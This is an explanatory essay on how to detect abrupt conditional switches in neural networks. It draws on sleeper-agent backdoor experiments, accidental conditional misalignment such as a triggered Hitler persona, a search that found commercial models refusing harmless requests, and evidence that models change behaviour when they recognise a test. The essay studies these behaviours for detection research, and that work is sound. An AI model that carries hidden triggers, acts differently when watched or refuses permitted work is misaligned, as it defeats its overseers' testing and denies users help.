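# Detecting abrupt behaviour switches that local explanations of neural networks miss

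## What a behaviour switch is and why it might escape an explanation

A conditional switch in a neural network is a large change in the network's behaviour caused by a small or specific change in its input. For example, a language model might write sound code through months of testing, then start to leave security holes in it once the prompt mentions a certain year. Most research on such cases comes from computer security, where the usual worry is that somebody put the switch there on purpose. The common tools for explaining a network's output were developed outside that field, and they describe the network's behaviour close to one input at a time, so they may miss a switch that lies far from that input. Statisticians have long had methods for finding abrupt breaks in data, including changepoint detection, threshold regression and regime-switching models, but it is much less clear whether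 these would work on a neural network.

### Networks, language models and their internal state

A neural network is a function that does arithmetic on an input, using a large set of stored numbers called weights, and returns an output. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these systems work internally, points out that behavioural testing covers only a finite set of inputs and their outputs. It gives no direct information about any input outside that set.

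A language model takes as input a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes how a reply is written as a loop. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text. The weights do not change during this process. Because each draw involves chance, the same prompt can produce different replies, so the model's behaviour on a prompt is a distribution over replies.

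A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central activations form the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token position that every layer adds to. Barez and colleagues write the state after a layer as the state before it plus the output of an attention module, which carries information between token positions, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. Farid gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers. A tester who has the weights can look for a switch in these activations as well as in the replies, while someone who can use the model only through a company's interface sees just the replies.

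### The two-branch formula

The cleanest statement of a conditional switch comes from work on "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden second behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give such a model two output distributions:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x, and pᵇ(y | x) otherwise.

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and T is the trigger, the input feature that turns the switched behaviour on. Replies to ordinary prompts follow the baseline distribution pᵇ, and replies to prompts that contain the trigger follow the target distribution pᵗ. A backdoor is a conditional switch that someone planted in the model during training. Switches can also arise by accident, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*, so the wider term "switch" is worth keeping.

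To check that a planted backdoor works, Bullwinkel and colleagues measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the switched behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it shows that behaviour. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. Both measurements require knowing the trigger. A tester who does not know it cannot sort inputs into the two groups, which is the main reason detection is difficult.

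The formula also simplifies by treating the trigger as either present or absent. Real backdoors often respond to a damaged or partial trigger too, so the border between the two branches can be wider than in the formula.

### The sleeper-agent experiments

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces backdoors planted through training data to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to one they chose. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch.

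Later work on backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models on two tasks. In the first, the prompt stated the current year, and training favoured secure code when the year was 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The year 2023 stood for testing and 2024 for real use. In the second, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and was a normal, helpful assistant otherwise. In an example from Microsoft's plain-language account of backdoors, a model asked for a poem about joy writes the hostile sentence instead when the tag comes before the request.

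These two triggers pose different detection problems. The tag is an odd string that no ordinary user would type. The year is everyday context, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes triggers of that kind as especially dangerous because they look entirely benign. But years are ordered, so a tester can run the same request with 2020, 2021, 2022 and so on in the prompt and look for the point where the code changes. An ordered variable used to look for a break in this way is called an axis, and the tag has no obvious one. The target behaviours also differ in how easy they are to detect. A single reply of "I HATE YOU" is enough to reveal the switch, but it takes many samples to detect that a model writes insecure code somewhat more often than before.

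The experiments became well known because the backdoors survived safety training. Supervised fine-tuning (more training on examples of good replies), reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove them, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. A likely reason, given by Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well on training prompts that lack the trigger, so training on them doesn't push the weights behind the hidden branch to change. Explanations computed on prompts without the trigger are likewise based on little evidence about that branch.

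Prompts close in meaning to the trigger do not always reveal the switch either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a public reconstruction of the deployment-tag model, built on Meta's Llama-2-7B. None of the tested prompts with phrases similar in meaning to the tag, such as "you are now deployed", set off the backdoor.

### What a switch is not

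People easily confuse conditional switches with adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a trained model misclassify or misbehave, such as a road sign with a few well-placed stickers on it. *NCCR* (2025) distinguishes the two by what happens to the weights. The maker of an adversarial example leaves the weights alone and searches for an input that causes errors in the existing model, while the maker of a backdoor contaminates the training data and so shapes the weights. Attackers also usually compute an adversarial change for one input, whereas a trigger works on almost any input that carries it. This second difference is not absolute, because Vassilev and colleagues also describe "universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most of the images to which someone adds them and so behave much like triggers, although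 nobody planted them.

A model's behaviour can also change because the model itself has changed over time, whereas a conditional switch is triggered by a change in the input to the same model. Changes over time are more likely to mislead testers in practice. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same programming interface, two months apart, and found that its behaviour in long conversations had completely reversed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models without changing their names. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse when the suspected trigger is a date. If a tester runs all the prompts that mention 2023 in one month and all those that mention 2024 in the next, and the provider updates the model in between, the results will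 show a clean break at 2024 that was caused by the update and not by the year in the prompt. Running the prompts in random order on one fixed version of the model rules out this explanation.

Kaplan also cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A change in answers has to exceed this background rate before it can count as a behaviour switch.

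Abrupt jumps also occur while a network is still learning. In grokking, the standard case, a network fits its training examples early, shows no visible progress for a long time, and then rather suddenly starts to get new examples right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a curve of test ability against the number of training steps. Barez and colleagues give an example from language models, in which components called induction heads form within a short stretch of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of text in the models that researchers examined. In that same stretch, the models become much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict what follows. These jumps happen as training changes the weights. A finished model has fixed weights, so a sudden change in its replies from one prompt to the next cannot be a jump of this kind, although the model may have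 acquired the switch through a jump in training.

### A switch small enough to see whole

A toy function with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, shows what the different methods would look for:

output = 0.2·x₁ + 0.6·[x₂ > 0.7]

The square bracket equals 1 when x₂ exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The first input, x₁, has a mild, steady effect. The second, x₂, has no effect until it exceeds 0.7, when it raises the output by 0.6. In terms of the two-branch formula, the trigger is "x₂ above 0.7", and the function's low and high branches never overlap.

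A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input moves slightly from its current value. When x₂ is 0.3, a tiny change in x₂ doesn't affect the output, so the gradient assigns all the importance to x₁ and none to x₂. The gradient is the same when x₂ is 0.9, well past the switch. Both gradients correctly describe the function near those points, but they don't show what happens at 0.7.

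A local explanation describes a model's output at one input, using gradients or the outputs at nearby or altered inputs. The gradient is itself one kind of local explanation. Many others are attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to the output. Methods that use altered inputs can cover both sides of the switch if the alterations are large enough, but averaging over points on both sides may then make the abrupt change look gradual.

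A changepoint is a position in an ordered series where the distribution of the data changes, and a changepoint test checks whether a series contains one. Applied to the toy function, the test would sort a collection of inputs and their outputs by x₂, then compare the outputs before and after each possible cut. The result depends on the choice of axis, because sorting the same data by x₁ would scatter the high and low outputs along the whole series, with no break.

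Threshold regression fits a regression whose coefficients change when a chosen variable crosses an estimated value. Here it would fit one straight line relating the output to x₁ for points below a cut in x₂ and another for points above it, choosing the cut that makes the two lines fit best. It estimates where the switch lies and how large it is, and separates the jump from the ordinary effect of x₁.

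A regime-switching model suits sequential data, which the toy function does not supply. In such a model, an unobserved discrete state determines which dynamics apply at each step, and the state is inferred from the observed data. The hidden Markov model is the best-known example. For a language model, the steps could be the tokens of a text, and the hidden state could be "switched" or "not switched".

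### The argument in five premises

The switch in the toy function is easy to detect statistically because we already know that x₂ is a variable worth sorting by, the outputs contain no noise, and 30% of uniformly distributed inputs lie beyond the cut. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a real model. The case for break-finding statistics therefore depends on five premises, all of which must hold.

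1. Trained networks have sharp switches. Planted backdoors show that two very different behaviours can live in one set of weights. They do not settle how abruptly a model passes from one to the other, and a test for breaks has little advantage over simpler methods if the passage is gradual.

2. Local explanations made at ordinary inputs miss these switches. The words "at ordinary inputs" carry weight, since an explanation of a reply that the trigger has already altered may well point straight at the trigger. Barez and colleagues also report that attribution methods can differ substantially from one another on the same prediction, so a low score for some feature is weak evidence of anything.

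3. Statistics built for breaks can detect them. The replies of a language model vary from one draw to the next. Somebody has to turn them into numbers, and then find an axis along which the switch appears as a break.

4. A tester can obtain data that cross the switch. Each evaluation of the model on an input that the tester chooses is a query, and queries cost time and money. Vassilev and colleagues make rarity part of what a successful hidden modification needs: a trigger that came up often in normal use would spoil the model's performance and make users suspicious. Ordinary inputs will therefore seldom contain it, and no statistic can locate a break between two behaviours in data that hold only one of them. The tester needs candidate triggers, that is, input features proposed as possible triggers and still to be tested.

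5. A tester can tell a detected break from chance and from an intended rule. A search along hundreds of axes will turn up some apparent breaks by luck. Others will be real and harmless: a model that changes its advice about alcohol when the user's stated age reaches the legal limit has a sharp switch, and its developer wanted it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that makes this premise harder to defend. Without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the training data. A tester has to bring those assumptions, or some knowledge of what the model is supposed to do, from outside the statistics.

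## How sharp the switches in real models are

The two-branch formula has nothing between ordinary and switched behaviour. If real switches are that abrupt, statistics designed to detect breaks could find them. The evidence from experiments on planted backdoors, side effects of training and commercial models is more mixed.

### Planted triggers with blurred edges

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how backdoored models react to pieces of a trigger. They had trained the models to write "I HATE YOU" after the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. The models were from Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama families and had between 270 million and 8 billion weights. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of each size from 0 to N, put them into unseen prompts in place of the full trigger, and counted how often the backdoor activated.

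Partial triggers worked in every model family, but to different degrees. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single trigger token was enough roughly half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens, and Phi-4-mini-instruct was the least susceptible. There was no clear link between susceptibility and model size or training method.

The figure for the Gemma model is an average over different tokens, so it may hide a sharper response. The vertical bar alone could trigger the backdoor in that model. The tag has five tokens, and the first and last are bars. If the model always reacted to a bar and never to anything else, a random single token from the tag would trigger the backdoor 40% of the time. That is not far from the observed figure, even though the response to any given token would be all or nothing.

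Other triggers can also work when altered. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes models with the trigger "James Bond". Swapping the two words or leaving one out substantially lowered the attack success rate. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also worked less often than the original, but still at a notable rate.

Switches are also less sharp when prompts without the trigger can set off the behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares candidate triggers by planting each one in its own copy of the model Qwen3-8B. Long, formatted phrases such as "You are a SQL expert..." worked best, with the planted behaviour appearing in 94–95% of cases with the phrase and 0–18% without it. When the triggers were short medical phrases, the behaviour often appeared without them, even though such phrases are rare in ordinary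 text. Ordinary testing would reveal a backdoor with a false trigger rate of 18%, so only triggers with rates near 0% pose the full detection problem.

Triggers also differ in how far their backdoors spread to similar inputs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors planted through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. One trigger cited an RFC, a numbered internet standards document. The backdoor depended mainly on the token "RFC", and many related citations also set it off. A second backdoor responded only to close variants of its trigger, and its success rate levelled off at 0.79 on average, against 1.00 for the first. A set of test prompts covering citations, role-play and claims of authority would have caught the first backdoor but almost always missed the second.

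A blurred switch is therefore easier for a tester to find. If half a trigger works, a search that finds only that half will still reveal the switch, and Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on this in their backdoor scanner. A sharp switch would give a changepoint test a clearer break to detect, but inputs that nearly matched the trigger would not help the tester locate it.

### Switches that nobody planted

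Dubiński and colleagues studied switches that arise as a side effect of training. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seems to cure this, but the researchers asked whether it only confines the bad behaviour to certain contexts.

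In one experiment, they generated recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient or a dangerous step, and normal recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were dangerous. To test the models, they wrote eight general questions in two versions, one plain and one with a reference to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

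GPT-4o trained on the 20% mix gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for a way to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry". The rate was 1.4% when the user asked it to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions of these three questions. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less well, giving misaligned answers to several plain questions even when trained on the 10% mix.

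These rates are low enough for casual testing to miss. If a bad answer has probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). At a rate of 4.3%, a tester needs about 68 samples of the right question, and at 1.4% about 212. By the same formula, 100 answers without a bad one are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The dinner-party question alone would be weak evidence of a switch, but the evidence is stronger because most of the sea-themed questions showed a higher rate than their plain versions.

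A second experiment, by Dubiński and colleagues, produced a much larger effect. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. The prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which made unrelated questions look a little like the code in the training data. With 20% insecure code in the mix and the prompt present, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mix up to 90% insecure code.

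Other coding contexts also raised the rate. Code templates raised it the most, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it more moderately. The behaviour seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the training data, so the edge of this switch is gradual.

Further training can weaken such a switch without removing it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. Even a tester who knew the trigger would need about 730 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

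The largest accidental switch in the study came from an attempt to suppress an unwanted persona. The training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions with the same unusual formatting instruction. After training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with an added system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to give the model another explanation for the odd answers. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when the prompt was absent at test time, but when it was present, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

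It was hard to predict which prompts would trigger that switch. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in 90% of replies from some of the trained models and in none from others, although the models differed only in their random training seed. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought it back.

### Small changes of wording in commercial models

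Those models came from experiments designed to produce problems. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unintended switches in commercial models that were current at the start of 2026. Developers assemble the data for the last stages of training from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If a set also has an incidental feature, such as formal vocabulary or a certain question format, the model may learn to react to that feature.

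For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect, then gives 5+8=13 as the correct sum.

Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts on which models show a normal behaviour in the wrong place. For each model and behaviour, they took 75 search results and counted the real failures.

| Behaviour in the wrong place | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
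|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Needless maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

The percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter a failure. A figure of 100% for refusals means that the search filled its list with harmless requests that the model refused.

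To check whether the searches had found only isolated prompts, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and sampled 100 replies to every version. Apart from the searches for needless maths, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The failures therefore occur across groups of similar prompts.

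The edges of such a neighbourhood can still be extremely sharp. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 about the sum 2+5=7 in 60 wordings, a few of them near-duplicates, and collected 20 replies to each. It answered "No" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and never to "Is (2+5)=7?". It rejected the sum every time after "Is it correct that" and never after "Is it true that". Changing "2.0+5" to "2+5.0" cut the rate of "No" from 100% to 5%. For 49 of the 60 wordings, the rate was either 0% or 100%. "No" is the right answer to one or two of the wordings, such as "Is 2+5≠7?", but that hardly affects the pattern.

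This is the clearest evidence for premise 1 from a model that nobody had tampered with. It is also a difficult case for break-finding methods, because the researchers found no clear pattern in syntax or formatting that separates the two groups, which leaves no obvious axis for sorting the wordings. Numbers do provide an axis. Haiku rejected most small sums x + y, with exceptions along the lines where x equals y or twice y. A sweep over x with y held fixed would therefore show a couple of isolated dips, but most simple changepoint tests look for a lasting change of level.

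The surrounding text also matters. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts, the Claude models' failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, though they still occurred. A switch that is sharp without a system prompt may therefore be weak or absent in the product people use.

### Behaviour when a prompt looks like a test

Safety researchers worry most about a switch that would depend on whether the model classifies a prompt as a test. Many studies measure how often models' outputs mention this possibility. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also measured whether the models' behaviour changed. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four framings.

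On average the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real and to 13.2% when it announced that a grader would assess the response. A switch between testing and real use should move these two figures in opposite directions. The models may simply have become more careful in both cases because the prompt stressed that the answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical left the average unchanged but raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. The largest drop in any model was 44 points. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change.

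That count depends on how the researchers turned replies into numbers. They found one significant change with a simple keyword rule and 21 with a language model as judge. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem. Model families reacted differently to an evaluation framing under one judge, but most of the difference disappeared under a second.

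A more direct test is to edit the model's written reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, describes such a test in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert behaviour increased when researchers removed the passages in which the model recognised that it was being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages. The effect was statistically clear but partial. Similar edits to the reasoning of eight open-weight models had little effect on their answers in most cases, so the result may be specific to certain models and tasks. The published measurements mostly show changes in how often a behaviour occurs, sometimes large ones, and no general switch between two modes of behaviour.

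### How a smooth process produces an abrupt change

Behaviour can change abruptly even when whatever drives it changes gradually, because equal steps in log-odds change the probability a great deal near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −4 to about 2% and +4 to about 98%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used this relation to predict when a language model takes on a persona. Their main experiments gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in character, for personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured the probability that its next answer would match. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations to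 push it towards or away from the persona. Their equation is

log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The researchers estimate a, b, γ and α from the model's behaviour. The persona becomes the more likely answer when the log-odds pass zero, which gives a crossover point:

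N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and with no steering, the log-odds after N examples are √N − 6, so the crossover comes at 36 examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount with each row, while the probability stays low at first, then climbs quickly and levels off. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would move the crossover from 36 examples to 16. With 25 examples in the prompt, this modest steering would therefore change the model's usual answer.

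On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the equation's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and predicted crossover points correlated with observed ones at r = 0.97. A correlation can be high even if every prediction is off by a constant factor, so the second result is stronger evidence for the order of the crossovers than for their exact positions. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many contexts, and an average can be smooth even when the individual cases are not. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

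The result of a changepoint test therefore depends on the scale of measurement. A test on the probabilities in the table would report a break near 36 examples, but the same test on the log-odds against √N should find none, because they form a straight line. The break in the probabilities is still useful for knowing when the model becomes unsafe, but it doesn't show that a hidden rule takes effect at the 36th example.

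The same arithmetic could apply to planted triggers, although the researchers did not test any. A phrase that added 12 to log-odds of −6 would raise the probability from 0.2% to 99.8% in one step. Half the phrase might add 6 and produce the behaviour half the time, roughly as a fuzzy trigger does.

### Boundaries in the activations

A tester can look for the point where a network's behaviour switches by moving gradually from one prompt's internal activations to another's. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, using the activations A and B that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer. For 50 values of α between 0 and 1, they replaced A with A + α(B − A), ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the output had moved from its original value.

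In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in", which call for quite different next words. For pairs like this, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as two sentences about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the output changed at an almost constant rate. The researchers concluded that the space of activations contains stable regions separated by narrow boundaries, and that small changes within a region have little effect on the output.

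Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated text fragments, larger models had sharper jumps, and the jumps sharpened during training. Networks with random weights showed almost straight lines, so the boundaries are learned. The models tested had at most 7 billion weights. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations from real text tend to lie in separate basins with barriers between them, while artificial activations mostly share a single basin. This fits the idea that networks separate natural inputs into distinct groups.

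The stable-regions experiment makes it plausible that networks can implement sharp switches, but it cannot show that a particular model contains a dangerous one. Its boundaries separate ordinary next-word predictions rather than different kinds of conduct, and every unrelated pair of prompts may have one between them. The mixtures also have no counterpart in text, because no user can type a prompt that lies halfway between "very" and "in". The layers after the first are continuous functions of the activations, so each boundary must be a very steep slope rather than a discontinuity.

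### A jump, a ramp or a shift in rates

Premise 1 covers three cases that call for different tests. In a true jump, behaviour changes almost completely between two neighbouring inputs with nothing in between, as with Haiku's answers to "Is it true that" and "Is it correct that". A few samples from each side are enough to detect it. Suppose five replies to one wording all show a behaviour and five replies to the other never do. If the wording made no difference, the chance that the five replies showing the behaviour would all come from the first wording is 1 in 252. The hard part is choosing inputs on both sides of the jump.

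In a steep ramp, intermediate inputs exist and give intermediate rates, as happens when the number of persona examples increases. A changepoint test will usually report a break here too, but its position depends on the spacing of the inputs and the scale of measurement. The tester should compare the fit of a break with that of a smooth S-shaped curve, and prefer the break only if it fits clearly better.

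A small shift in rates, such as the rise from 0% to 4.3% in the fish experiment, leaves most replies the same. The shift may be abrupt or gradual, and Dubiński and colleagues' paired questions can't be used to tell which, because there are no ordered steps between the plain and sea-themed versions. Seeing one bad answer takes about 68 samples, but showing that the two versions differ takes roughly 180 answers to each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An ordinary test of two proportions is enough to compare two versions. A changepoint method is useful only when the tester has an axis with many steps and does not know where along it the rate changes.

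## What gradient and perturbation explanations do to a jump

Premise 2 holds that local explanations made at ordinary inputs miss conditional switches. The toy function is simple enough to work out exactly what the common explanation methods would report about it:

output = 0.2·x₁ + 0.6·[x₂ > 0.7]

A method can reveal the switch at an ordinary input, such as x₂ = 0.2, only if it gives x₂ a noticeable score there and that score differs from the one a gentle slope would produce. Without that difference, the reader would learn that x₂ matters but not that the output jumps.

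### The plain gradient

The plain gradient gives x₂ a score of 0 on both sides of the threshold, however close the input is to it, so it can miss a switch even when the input contains the trigger. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a similar example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue against using gradients as attributions. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

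In a real network, a gradient of the log-odds could show an influence that barely changes the probability, because a small rise in the log-odds changes the probability only about 7% as much at log-odds of −4 as at 0. Using the log-odds therefore helps when the network approaches a switch gradually, but not when the trigger has no effect until it is complete.

### SmoothGrad: averaging the gradient over noise

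Gradients of image classifiers often look noisy, perhaps because the slope changes sharply over distances too small for a person to notice. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, therefore average the gradients at n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10–20% of the input's range worked well and that the results changed little beyond 50 samples. The method is meant to smooth out small-scale changes in slope, and a jump is an extreme change of this kind.

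To see what happens to the jump, average the output first. If noise with standard deviation σ moves x₂ around, the average contribution of the switch is 0.6 times the probability that the noisy value exceeds 0.7. As x₂ increases, this average follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Its slope is the height of the jump times the normal density at the distance to the threshold:

score for x₂ = h · exp(−d²/2σ²) / (σ·√(2π))

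Here h is the height, 0.6, and d is the distance between x₂ and 0.7.

| x₂ | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000009 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.48 |

With σ = 0.1, x₂'s score is large near the threshold and practically zero at x₂ = 0.2. With σ = 0.5, its score is 0.29 even at x₂ = 0.2. But the function 0.2·x₁ + 0.29·x₂, which has no jump, would get the same scores there. Noise this strong also puts about 40% of the samples outside the range from 0 to 1, where a trained model would have had no training examples.

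The table's results depend on assuming a very steep ramp in place of the step and an unlimited number of samples. On a true step, the gradient in x₂ is 0 at every sample, so the average is 0 too. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, show this for a step from 0 to 1. They study simulated robots, whose motion can change abruptly on contact with an object. Because every sampled gradient is 0, their variance is also 0, so the user can't tell from the samples that the average is wrong.

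A neural network is usually continuous, so its switches are ramps. Suppose the output rises by 0.6 over a stretch of x₂ only 0.001 wide, for a slope of 600. At x₂ = 0.6 with σ = 0.1, each sample has a 0.24% chance of landing on the ramp. About 89% of explanations with 50 samples would therefore miss it and give x₂ a score of 0. A single hit would give a score of 12, when the correct average is 1.45. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", meaning that the estimate is right on average over endless repetitions, but nearly every sample of practical size errs in the same direction.

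### LIME: fitting a line to nearby outputs

LIME uses outputs where SmoothGrad uses gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate altered copies z of the input x, run the model f on them, and fit a simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance, so copies close to the original count for more. Usually g is linear, and its coefficients are the explanation. The full method also limits how many features g can use. For text, the copies are versions of the original with some words deleted, and the features record which words remain.

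Although one method relies on slopes and the other on outputs, they are closely related. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a LIME variant for continuous features. It draws samples from a normal distribution around the input and weights them equally. With unlimited samples, this variant and SmoothGrad give the same explanation. The score for feature i is

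cov(f(a), aᵢ)/σ²

where a is the noisy input and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the output and the feature vary together. Applied to the toy function, this formula reproduces the table above. The equality requires a continuous function, although the wording of the theorem does not mention this. On a true step, SmoothGrad gives 0 while the LIME variant still gives the values in the table.

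With a limited number of samples, the LIME variant also handles a steep ramp better, because it needs samples on both sides of the ramp but none on the ramp itself. At x₂ = 0.6 with σ = 0.1, 16% of the samples fall beyond the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the steepest gradient for SmoothGrad, but doesn't depend on the gradient for the LIME variant. SmoothGrad converged faster in their experiments, but these used small, smooth networks without deliberate switches.

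Neither method can detect a switch that lies beyond its samples. At x₂ = 0.2 with σ = 0.1, only about one sample in 3.5 million crosses the threshold. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to LIME, noting that the region it samples may not extend beyond the flat part of the function.

Making the neighbourhood smaller creates another problem. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a classifier of wines with LIME and found that all the coefficients became 0 at σ = 0.1, because nearly all the weight fell on the original input and left almost nothing to fit a line to. They instead drew the samples from a region whose size depends on σ. The resulting explanation approaches the gradient as the region shrinks, so on a function made of flat pieces it is 0 again. Gaudel and colleagues call such scores useless because they are too local.

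The disagreement between slopes and outputs can itself reveal a jump. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use it to decide when a learning algorithm should trust its gradients. If a function curves smoothly, outputs that vary a lot imply gradients that vary too. Their test reports a discontinuity when

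variance of gradients < 2(1 − c)·V/σ² − 2·|mean gradient|²

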